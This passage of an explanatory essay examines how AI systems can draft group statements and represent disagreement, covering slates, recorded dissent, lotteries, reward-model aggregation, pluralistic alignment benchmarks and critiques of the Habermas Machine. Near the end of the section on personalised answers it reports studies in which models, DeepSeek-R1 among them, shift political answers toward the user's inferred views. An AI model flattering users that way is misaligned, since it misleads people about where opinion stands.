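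PROSE has the highest average in every column, although two of the four differences on the obesity drug were not statistically significant. It even beat the slates of five statements, which were two to three times as long. But GPT-4o gave all these scores, and no patient or resident saw a slate. PROSE's averages are also close to the middle of the scale, which may be the best a method can do with two to four words per person.

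Boehmer and colleagues then took 100 statements that PROSE had considered for each slate and checked whether a large enough coalition had reason to demand each one. For PROSE's slates, 5% to 19% of the statements had such a coalition, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods. So PROSE didn't fully meet its own standard, but it came closer than the other methods.

### One text that records dissent

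A council that asked for the residents' view may not want a slate of two or three statements. It could keep one main statement and add what the minority thinks. In the 2022 smoking case, the statement hid one person's disagreement. Adding "One of us would also ban smoking at home" would have corrected that without changing the majority's position.

Committees and courts have long published dissenting views alongside the majority's. When Britain's Royal Commission on the Poor Laws reported in 1909, four of its members, including the social reformer Beatrice Webb, signed a minority report that proposed abolishing the poor law and using public services to prevent poverty. The government didn't adopt the plan, but the report became an influential early argument for a welfare state. In 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the US Supreme Court to dissent when it upheld racial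 segregation on trains. The Court rejected segregation in public schools in 1954. A slate of two or three statements would not have guaranteed Harlan's view a place, because he was only one of the eight judges who decided the case.

These dissents helped later readers by preserving a losing argument. More immediately, a recorded dissent stops the text from attributing a view to people who reject it, and shows the council which objection it will meet if it acts on the statement. It can also improve the majority's text. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, another Supreme Court justice, wrote in *The Role of Dissenting Opinions* (2010) that a sharp dissent by Antonin Scalia had made her majority opinion in a 1996 case much better than her early drafts.

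But recording a view can also downplay it. Three paragraphs against the flats followed by "some residents raised concerns about housing" would make ten people in thirty sound like a handful. Judges write their own dissents, but here the model would probably write both the majority's text and the minority's sentence, and the DeliberationBank results suggest that models are worse at representing people who feel out of step. The council could reduce both problems by giving the numbers and letting the dissenters approve the wording.

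Recording dissent may also, less obviously, discourage the drafter from looking for agreement. If the supporters of the flats get a sentence at the end, the drafter has less reason to look for a text like W, which all four supporters and the doubtful opponent would accept. Before it records an objection, the system should therefore ask the dissenters what change to the main text would satisfy them.

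Recorded dissent also needs a limit, since thirty people could have thirty reservations. A reasonable rule is to record a person's dissent if the text contradicts their view, but not if it only leaves out a point they wanted included. The carer's dissent would be recorded if the text said that nobody would miss the car park, but if it just didn't mention disabled bays, he would have to ask for a revision instead.

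Some institutions choose not to publish dissent. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment without separate opinions, which gives readers one clear answer and makes it harder for governments to put pressure on individual judges. Residents may need similar protection, because in a group of thirty neighbours, a sentence about a man who drives his mother to the surgery would identify him even without his name.

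### Drawing a statement by lot

If the council must publish one text and the group is divided, it could choose the text by lottery. Blair and Larson describe a lottery that gives every possible statement a probability, in addition to their search for a single statement that suits the least satisfied person. They consider a lottery fair if it is in the ex-ante core, where "ex ante" means before the draw. A lottery is in the core if no coalition could do better for its members by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its own choice.

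In symbols, let Uᵢ(p) be the utility that person i can expect from lottery p. A coalition S in a group of n people blocks p if there is another lottery q such that

(|S| / n) × Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every member i, and the left side is strictly larger for at least one of them. The fraction is there because four people in ten control only 40% of the probability, and the comparison treats the remaining 60% as worthless to them.

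Suppose the only texts are X and V. All six opponents value X at 1 and V at 0, and the four supporters value X at 0 and V at 1. If the council publishes X, the supporters get 0, and they block it because their 40% share of the probability would give them 0.4. If the council tosses a fair coin, the opponents get 0.5, and they block that because their 60% share would give them 0.6. Only a draw with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of V is in the core.

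Blair and Larson find such a lottery by maximising the product of everyone's expected utilities. In the example, if p is the chance of X, the product is p⁶(1 − p)⁴, which is largest when p is 0.6.

In general, when p maximizes the product, shifting a little probability from p towards any other lottery q can't increase it. By calculus, the ratios Uᵢ(q)/Uᵢ(p) therefore sum to at most n over all n people. But if a coalition S could block p, each member would have a ratio of at least n/|S|, and at least one would have more. Their ratios alone would then sum to more than n, which is impossible.

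The product rule sometimes selects one text with certainty. If everyone valued W at 0.7, the rule would give W all the probability, because the opponents could secure only 0.6 on their own and the supporters only 0.4. In this example, any text worth at least 0.6 to everyone removes the need for a draw.

With real texts, a compromise would probably be much less likely to win. In Blair and Larson's lottery, a person's utility for a statement is the product of the probabilities that the person's model gives its tokens. If each token of a 50-token compromise is 80% as likely as the corresponding token of a person's favourite text, the compromise has 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014, of the favourite's utility. People seldom care that much about wording, but the rule would treat them as if they did and give nearly all the probability to texts that closely match somebody's own view.

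Blair and Larson tested the guarantee on a very small tree of tokens, with three choices at each of four steps, or 81 possible sequences. Random lists of numbers represented both the words and the people. No coalition could block their lottery, however polarised the group was. Coalitions could block both a lottery that gave every sequence the same chance and the single sequence with the highest total utility, increasingly so as polarisation grew.

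Statements of ordinary length have far too many possible versions for this method. Even with only two choices per token, a 50-token statement has about a million billion versions. Blair and Larson suggest choosing a chunk of text at a time instead. With ten-token chunks and two choices for each chunk, the same statement would have only 32 versions. The lottery would still be in the core, but only relative to those 32. Blair and Larson prove that there is no limit to how much this restriction can reduce the product of utilities, since the chunks may exclude the statements that everybody values most. They compare this to an election, where voters can choose only among the candidates who stand.

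### Whether a fair chance is any consolation

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that when people have equal claims to something they can't all have, a lottery can partly satisfy those claims. If two patients need the last dose of a drug, tossing a coin gives each a chance, which each can reasonably ask for. A resident who supports the flats could likewise argue that a 40% chance of V is a reasonable thing to ask for, especially if majority rule would give her side no chance.

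However, the comparison fails in an important respect, because there is only one dose, while the council can print two statements, or a statement and a dissent, so supporters and opponents don't have to compete for the space. A supporter who loses the draw is also misrepresented, not just deprived of a benefit. If X is drawn, the council publishes "we oppose the flats" in her name, which is as false of her as it would have been after a majority vote, and readers of the local paper won't know that V had a 40% chance.

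The council could tell them by printing both texts with their probabilities, but that would be publishing a slate, and the draw would only add an arbitrary winner.

A lottery is easier to defend when the text has no official status. Blair and Larson say the results of their methods should contribute to discussion rather than serve as binding decisions until people understand the methods better. A lottery could reasonably determine which statement a public meeting discusses first, because anyone the statement misrepresents would be there to object.

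### What the worst-served person gains

In the group of ten, the supporters are the people whom X serves worst. With the slate of two statements, they get a text they score 7 instead of one they score 1. With a recorded dissent, X remains the main text but is no longer presented as their view. If X and V are the only options, the lottery gives them a 40% chance of getting the text they like best.

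Each of these improvements has a drawback. The slate leaves the group without a single position. The council has to decide what to do about two contradictory statements, and a developer or a newspaper could quote either one alone. A text with a dissent still gives the council a position to act on, though with less force than apparent unanimity would have. The lottery may have the most serious drawbacks, because it has a 40% chance of publishing V, which six people in ten reject, and a second draw could reverse the first.

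The ranking changes for someone whose view nobody else shares. Among the thirty contributors, the carer can't claim a place on a slate of five statements, because that takes six people. In a lottery, his ideal text would have a one in thirty chance if nobody else valued it at all. A recorded dissent can include his view in one sentence. For the ten people who want the flats, a slate of three is better than a one-sentence dissent, because it gives them a full statement with room for their reasons and conditions.

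## Language-model answers that show a range of values

Most people who ask a language model about a contested question don't belong to a group that wants a joint statement. A resident might ask a chatbot whether a town should build flats on a public car park. The chatbot's developer hasn't collected users' opinions on this question or chosen a rule for combining them. The chatbot still has to respond, and unless it knows who is asking, it will tend to give supporters and opponents of the flats much the same answer.

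### How pooled ratings settle a disagreement

Developers shape these answers partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers that score highly. Unlike the agreement predictor, the reward model takes only the question and the answer as input, so it has to give a single score to an answer that some raters like and others dislike.

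Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's income or values. The usual training method assumes that

P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u(a) is the score of answer a. With hidden context, they prove, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, which here means the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative. This happens because the best-fitting scores have to predict each answer's total number of wins correctly, even if they get individual pairs wrong.

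Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the car-park question. Sixty rank keeping the parking first, building a smaller block second and building all 40 flats third. The other forty rank the smaller block first, all 40 flats second and keeping the parking third.

| Answer | Preferred to "keep the parking" | Preferred to "build a smaller block" | Preferred to "build all 40 flats" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
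| Keep the parking | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Build a smaller block | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Build all 40 flats | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer keeping the parking to either alternative, but the smaller block has the highest average, so the reward model scores it highest. The fitted scores imply that about 42% of raters prefer keeping the parking to the smaller block, but the actual share is 60%.

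This result depends on the developer showing raters "build all 40 flats", an answer that nobody ranks first. Without it, keeping the parking would have won by 60 to 40, and the chatbot would have learned to advise against building.

Here, pooling produces a compromise that nobody ranks last, but it can also hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its raters have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of students and 10 points better for the other 20%. The mention adds 1.2 points per student on average, but 80% of students prefer the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons,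 because the comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

The Borda result assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the model can give any answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and developers also train models on written rules, so a deployed chatbot only roughly follows a Borda count. But its users have less chance to object than the car park's residents, who could ask the council which combination rule it used. A chatbot's users see only the winning answer, and even the developer may not know that the raters disagreed about it.

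### Three ways to represent disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three alternatives to fitting an average preference. The first is named after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton answer includes every reasonable answer to the question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

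A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a culture, a philosophy or a value. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Asked about the car park, the three models might answer as follows.

| Form | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Overton | "Some people would keep the parking, especially for those who can't walk far. Others want all 40 flats because homes are scarce. Many would accept a smaller block if the council replaced the spaces." |
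| Steerable, with access for disabled people as the priority | "Build only if the disabled bays stay beside the surgery." |
| Distributional, for a town that splits 50, 30 and 20 | "Keep the parking" in 50 conversations out of 100, "build a smaller block" in 30, and "build all 40 flats" in 20 |

An Overton answer can serve as a group statement if the views in it come from the group. It resembles a text with recorded dissent but has no main position. The council could truthfully publish it as an account of what residents think, but not as a position they share.

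A steerable model gives one perspective at a time, so it can't represent a divided group by itself. Asking it to answer as "the residents" doesn't solve this, because Sorensen and colleagues point out that members of a population may still disagree. A steerable model could be useful earlier in the process, to write varied candidate statements or the separate texts of a slate.

A distributional model can't produce a group statement, because the range of views appears only across many answers. Each answer is drawn at random from that range, so using one as the council's statement has the same drawbacks as choosing the statement by lot. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional models for other purposes, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before sending it to people.

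### Whether people find their own view in the answer

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested Overton pluralism by asking people whether they felt represented by models' answers. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to resemble the country in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political, and the rest covered matters such as religion, work and family. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective.

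The researchers then grouped people by their votes, using a method adapted from Polis. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, and its score is

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found.

A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

| | Share of viewpoints covered | Weighted by people |
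|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3-27B (lowest) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| An answer that covers only the largest viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| All eight models' answers together | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On average, the models covered about two in five viewpoints. An answer that satisfied only the largest group would have beaten seven of the eight models on the weighted score, so the models didn't simply give the majority view. On gun control, about 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, but seven models covered none of the six viewpoints, including that one. The eighth, o4-mini, covered two.

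However, a score of 1 may not be a sensible target. About 60 people answered each question, and the method found 19 viewpoints on a question about firing government workers, or roughly three people per viewpoint. An answer that satisfied all 19 groups would be long and hard to use. The ratings also don't show why someone felt poorly represented. A supporter of gun control might give a low rating because the answer left out their view, or because it gave the other side equal space. A low rating for the second reason would count against the kind of answer the benchmark is meant to reward.

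People in an earlier study tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance. But a bland, centrist answer could well look neutral while representing few people.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later scored three newer models on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. These scores are less reliable than those based on human ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging a person's ratings of the other answers. Using the predictions instead of human ratings also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.23 to 0.33.

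In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) took viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads. They split the comments into single claims, grouped similar claims, and had a program check which groups a model's answer expressed. This is cheaper than recruiting people, but it measures whether a view appears in the answer, not whether people who hold that view would recognise it. Peer reviewers objected that the method mostly ignores how many people hold each view, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male.

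Both tests produce a coverage score, which does not show what the answers leave out. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises existing Overton measures for not identifying the topics that models omit. This matters to the carer who needs the disabled bays, because the missing three fifths could be minor variations on other views or could include his.

### Whether steering produces caricature

Sorensen and colleagues warned that steering a model towards a broadly defined group could reduce its members to a stereotype, and several tests from 2026 suggest that it does.

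*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared the answers of language-model personas of Korean citizens with survey results on eight questions. The personas' answers differed from those of the matching demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. On six questions, at least one simulated group was almost unanimous, though the real groups were much more divided. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

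American personas have a related fault in that their answers depend too much on party. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' answers as in real people's. The personas' opinions on separate subjects, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Personas of the same party also differed less from one another than real party members do.

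More detailed profiles don't necessarily help. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), personas with full political profiles attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other. Removing parts of the profile narrowed the gap, but no version matched all three of the study's human benchmarks.

These errors would be especially harmful in drafting a group statement. In the group of ten residents, one opponent had doubts and would accept a smaller block if the council replaced the parking. A model simulating "an opponent of the flats" would probably leave out that person's doubts and so miss the best prospect of a compromise.

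A test of whether a model can be steered toward a group's views has to check more than whether its answers change. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend comparing the answers with what members of the group actually said, and including questions on which different groups agree. Steering should leave a faithful model's answers to those questions largely unchanged, whereas a model that relies on stereotypes may show a disagreement that doesn't exist.

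Reward models may barely respond to steering. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) told them which kind of person to judge for and found almost no statistically significant effects. Most of the models matched human opinion better without the instruction. A builder therefore can't expect that adding a contributor's age and gender will turn a general reward model into a good predictor of whether that person will agree with a statement. The contributor's written opinion is a much better guide to what they think.

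### Matching the shares of opinion

Researchers usually test distributional pluralism with opinion surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center to see which Americans' views the models of the time resembled. This and other studies from the period found that many models' answers leaned towards those of liberal and wealthy people. Those models are now out of date, but researchers still use the surveys.

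*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a model write perspectives for people from different demographic groups, then combines its predictions of how they would answer. On four open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, the measured gap between the predicted and real shares of people giving each answer was between 8.4% and 26.4% smaller than with an earlier method, Modular Pluralism. This is a useful improvement, but the remaining gap could still be large.

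A close match can also hide the loss of a minority view. One common measure of the gap adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total:

D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|),

where p₁ is the model's share for the first answer and q₁ is the population's. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers, while the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The gap is only 0.1, but the answer that one person in ten gave has disappeared.

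A model can match the overall population's answers exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that swapped the two percentages would correctly predict 50% overall but be off by 60 percentage points for each group.

A model may also be able to describe a split in opinion that its own answers don't reproduce. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how many people would choose each answer with the probabilities the model itself assigns to those answers. The estimates are closer in shape to human opinion, while the model's own probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options. For a contested question, asking a model to estimate how opinion divides may therefore be better than sampling its answers repeatedly. The estimate also fits into one text, so it could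 add the missing proportions to an Overton answer. But for a group of thirty, the council should count the group's opinions rather than ask a model to estimate them.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

An Overton answer has to leave some views out, so someone has to set the limits. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the answers, and then removing those that have too little support or fail some other test, such as safety. The developer would choose the population, the level of support and the test. A critic can fairly say that this only moves the value judgement from choosing one answer to choosing which answers to include.

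One reply is that every method excludes some views, and an answer with a single position excludes more than an answer that shows a range. A developer can also publish the limits it sets so that people can challenge them, whereas pooled ratings produce no list of rejected views to challenge.

This reply works better for widely held views than for rare ones. If a view needs the support of 10% of the population, the carer's concern about the disabled bays might not qualify. It could still qualify under the other half of the definition, because there is evidence that some patients can't walk from the main road. A developer that used only a poll would miss it. The demand to rank residents by birthplace raises the opposite problem, because in some towns it might have enough support to qualify. An Overton answer could report that some residents hold this view without presenting it as a reasonable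 option.

Setting the limits too wide is also a mistake. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity as well as coverage, because a model scored only on coverage could improve its score by inventing views. Validity is the share of views in an answer that people hold or regard as defensible.

### When a list of views gives false balance

Listing several views can make a settled question look open. For example, the survey found that the flats would shade only their own yard. The answer "some residents think the flats would darken the surgery, while others disagree" would be accurate about opinion but would mislead the reader about where the shadow would fall.

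Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger, and their definitions partly address it. They distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, and count an answer as correct if conclusive evidence supports it or nearly everyone accepts it. A question with a correct answer doesn't need a list of answers. However, a false belief can be popular enough to meet their test for a reasonable answer, so a developer has to check the evidence before counting supporters.

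Many questions combine facts and values. A survey can establish whether the flats would block daylight, but not how much daylight a neighbour should give up for someone else's home. A good answer would state the survey's result once, then set out the different views about what to do. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that factual knowledge can't settle, so their benchmark doesn't show whether models can do this.

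False balance can also arise between opinions, as when a slate gives each side one short statement even though nine in ten people agree with one side. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating the support or certainty behind each answer, though they noted in 2024 that models struggled with this. If no one has measured support, the answer should state that instead of giving a figure.

### Why personal answers don't settle the matter

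A chatbot could avoid all these choices by giving each user an answer that suits their values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes this personalisation as a kind of steerable pluralism. Personalisation is often the best approach for private decisions, since two people who want different things from a holiday don't need to agree on a destination.

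On public questions, tailoring answers to the user can keep people from learning that others disagree. Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed their own. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers were 0.30 away from those of Democratic voters when the model was given no cues about the person asking. The distance fell to 0.19 when that person seemed to be on the left and rose to 0.80 when they seemed to be on the right. Across the models in the study, cues about a non-partisan identity, such as being a student, had far smaller effects.

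*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can reflect many views across all its users while repeating each user's own view back to them. A developer could reduce this problem by personalising advice but still including the strongest opposing view. Wu and Bodhwani similarly separate personalisation from pluralism, because predicting what one user prefers doesn't show that a system represents the disagreement among users.

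Personal answers also can't replace a text that people have to share. The council needs one document about the car park. If thirty residents each sent in an answer that a chatbot had tailored to them, the council would have longer and more polished opinions than before, but it would still have to decide how to combine them.

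## What authority a group statement has

Suppose the council has chosen a rule and the system has returned W, the draft in which residents accept a smaller block if the council replaces the parking. The council could hand out W at a public meeting, print it in a report on what residents think, or adopt it as policy for the site. Different people would have grounds to complain in each case, even though the wording would be the same.

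### Discussing, reporting and deciding

A text for discussion doesn't have to express anyone's view. If W misrepresents E, E can say so at the meeting. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues even suggest that an AI could propose plans no participant had thought of, perhaps provocatively.

A report makes a factual claim about people. "Residents would accept a smaller block", for example, is false of any resident who wouldn't. The council can leave the future tenants out of a report on current residents, as long as the heading doesn't include them.

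A decision affects people whether or not they agreed to it, so the future tenants and the carer's mother also have a claim. The council also owes them reasons and a way to challenge the result. A decision can be legitimate despite E's objection, as majority decisions often are, but that doesn't entitle the council to say that E agreed.

| Use of the text | What it claims | Whose values it must take into account | What a badly represented person can do |
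|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | This is worth arguing about | Enough of the contributors' to start a useful argument | Object at the meeting |
| Report | These people think this | Those of everyone the heading names | Demand a correction |
| Decision | This will happen | Those of everyone with standing | Appeal, or vote against the people responsible |

A text can move down this table without anyone editing it. For example, an officer might quote the discussion draft as "the residents' view", and a committee might then cite the officer's report as its reason for building. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warn against using AI tools like these to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact. Enríquez and colleagues want language models kept at a distance from formal decisions, but support using them to help citizens inform themselves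 and argue with one another.

### Two public uses

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, asked people what they wanted for the area around Bowling Green. Nearly 8,000 people used Polis to propose about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. AI software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of over 80% of those who voted on them.

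The result was a report, and the county kept the power to decide. But a million votes on 4,000 ideas is about 250 votes per idea, so "80% agreement" typically described a few hundred of the 8,000 participants. Those participants had also chosen to take part. A summary that said "residents agree" would have left out both facts.

*Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a project in six middle-income countries that used AI to moderate discussions, not to write a group statement. People met by video in groups of 8 to 10, as part of about ten hours of discussion and expert panels. The software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was uncivil. The organisers then surveyed the participants and a control group. Survey results are less interesting to read than a statement, but they show how many people disagreed.

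### The case against aiming for consensus

Some critics object to the aim of consensus itself. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) that conflict is a permanent part of politics, and that every consensus reflects the balance of power at the time and excludes somebody. She thought democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight one another's ideas but accept one another's right to defend them. If the council announced that residents had settled on a smaller block, anyone still arguing for 40 flats would look like a troublemaker instead of a participant in a continuing dispute.

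Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, used the term "internal exclusion" in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) for cases where people are invited to a discussion but not taken seriously. Norms that favour calm, general and orderly argument give an advantage to people who have learned to speak that way, so she wanted more room for rhetoric and storytelling. The carer wrote about his mother and the walk from the main road. A group statement might turn that into "accessibility should be considered", which is unobjectionable but easy to forget.

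The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a related complaint about the Habermas Machine's procedure in "Computation and Deliberation" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024). He imagines people in isolated pods who develop policy by communicating only with the machine, and argues that this replaces deliberation with a search for wording that people will endorse. The 2024 study of the machine measured agreement, but not whether people came to respect or understand their opponents, so Sætra thinks it can't rule out an "illusion of consensus". He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe the machine is neutral.

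Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's design reflects a narrow idea of democracy, one that overemphasises agreement, confines participation to a private space, and limits people to producing and rating opinions.

The critics are right that nobody in the main experiments could ask another participant what they meant or answer their objection. Participants' reasons still enter the process, since the statements often include them and the critiques can add more, but nobody is obliged to answer them. For example, a resident who wants to remove the disabled bays never has to justify this to the carer whose mother would have to walk.

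### What the system's builders concede

Tessler and colleagues replied to some of these criticisms in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (August 2025). They responded to Sætra but not to Palomo Hernández, whose article did not appear until that October.

Their main reply is that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared belief. A statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion. They cite Mouffe in support of showing people which of their differences are legitimate. They also defend private contributions, which spare people the pressure to say what others want to hear. They add that greater scale would bring in people who are affected by the outcome but would never get into a meeting.

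They concede that the process largely lacks the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people can build face to face, and that a policy may fail in practice if its supporters don't trust one another. They leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the stakes were real, and who should train and run the system.

This is a good answer to the objection that a group statement must hide conflict. It is a weaker defence of the tested system, which selected statements by predicted approval and often began them with "we believe". It also doesn't restore the missing exchange of reasons. A council could do that by bringing the statement to a meeting where residents can question one another, but it would lose some of the speed that made the system attractive.

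### How opinions changed

The 2024 study tested whether people liked the statements and also whether their positions moved. For each group, Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the share that agreed with a blunt position statement and the share that disagreed. A group split 3 to 2 scores 20 points, a group split 4 to 1 scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Across the three main experiments, the gap grew by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a 3 to 2 group widens the gap by 40 points, so the average is equivalent to roughly one net change of this kind for every five discussions. In one experiment, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

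Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their groups did not become less divided. Mediation therefore seems to reduce division in a way that reading other people's views alone does not. The machine may not be essential, though, because in an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when they preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's.

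Opinions moved towards the original majority's side more often than towards the minority's. In the online assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population, every group discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
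| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows and more marginal for the others. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but chance could explain the increase.

The researchers tested whether a slant in the statements had caused these shifts. Groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side were not significantly more likely to move toward agreement. This is reassuring, but the test used the same rough text measure as the analysis of minority influence and could easily have missed a small effect.

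The asylum result shows why readers of a report need to know when opinion was measured. Before the process, 39% of participants favoured easier entry, and afterwards 51% did. The later figure may be a better guide to what the public would think after similar discussions, but most of the public hasn't had any. A government that printed only "a majority supports easier entry" would be reporting an opinion that most people in the country might not hold.

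### Whether later agreement shows that a text was fair

People change their minds for good reasons, such as a better argument, and bad ones, such as the pull of the larger side. A polished paragraph may also persuade them just because it is polished.

Participants' own accounts don't settle the matter. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases and hadn't changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of all cases, participants reported no change but preferred the group's text to their own. The machine may have put their view better than they had in five minutes of typing, or their view may have changed without their noticing. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that showing people an AI-written consensus may amount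 to "leading the witness".

A text can also create the agreement that people later cite in its favour. Suppose two similar groups of residents read different statements, W and X, and each group ends up agreeing with the one it read. Either result alone would look like a success, but together they would show that the choice of text had decided the outcome. Researchers could test for this by giving similar groups different drafts that had equal support beforehand, then measuring everyone's support again some weeks later.

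Discussion is supposed to change minds, and an opinion isn't more likely to be right because it came first, so people's opinions need not stay fixed. But agreement after the discussion shows only that people accept the text now. Judging whether the text is fair to them requires other evidence, such as how much of each side's original view it includes and whether the people who changed their minds can say what convinced them.

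A council that mainly wants a less hostile argument may not need to change anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested rewordings during online political arguments. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak. Neither side's policy positions changed.

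### When a divided group looks unanimous

Bakker and colleagues warned that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous. This can happen because the statement is written in one voice and doesn't record the vote. In most of the split rounds in their own evaluation, no statement won everyone's agreement, but a reader who saw only the statements could not have identified those rounds. Readers can be misled without anyone lying, for example if a busy officer copies the statement and leaves out the ratings.

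The obvious safeguard is to ask people to approve the text before it is published in their name. The vote has to include the option of publishing nothing. The final choice in the Habermas Machine experiments was between two statements and had no such option, so a person who disliked both could only pick one.

Suppose the council asks its thirty contributors whether it may publish W as their view. Eighteen say yes, four say no and eight don't reply. The council could describe this vote in several ways.

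| Description | What it hides |
|---|---|
| "Residents want a smaller block" | That anyone disagreed or failed to reply |
| "82% support a smaller block" | That this is 18 of the 22 who replied |
| "18 of 30 contributors support this text" | How each side voted |
| "9 of 10 supporters of the flats and 9 of 20 opponents support this text; 4 opponents reject it and 8 people did not reply" | Much less |

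Only the last description shows that fewer than half of the opponents have accepted the compromise. It is also the least quotable, so the council should print it directly under the statement instead of in an appendix.

The people who contribute to a text can't make it binding on everyone else by ratifying it. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. The recommendation mattered, but the assembly's members couldn't consent on behalf of the country, and the change took effect only after voters approved it in a referendum the following year.

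A right to withdraw lets each person decide whether the statement represents them, without giving them a veto over its content. If E withdraws, the heading changes from "thirty residents" to "twenty-nine residents", and the others keep their text. But the council should leave E's opinion in the system. If it removed the opinion and ran the system again, the new text would probably move further from E's view, and E would have lost influence by being honest.

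Withdrawal works only if people know about it, so the council has to send everyone the final wording and ask again whenever it changes. It should also decide in advance how many withdrawals would stop publication. Otherwise it could keep reducing the number in the heading until only the people who had wanted W from the start were left.

### Treating the text as an aid to reflection

Revel and Pénigaud would claim less for a group statement. They compare such texts to compasses, which help a group find its way, rather than fixed markers that prescribe one route. They think a group's will has no single form that a machine could find. It depends on the voting rule and on how people are asked, since they may vote differently in public and in secret. If those in power could present a text as exactly what the people want, they could silence opponents in the name of a will the opponents supposedly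 shared.

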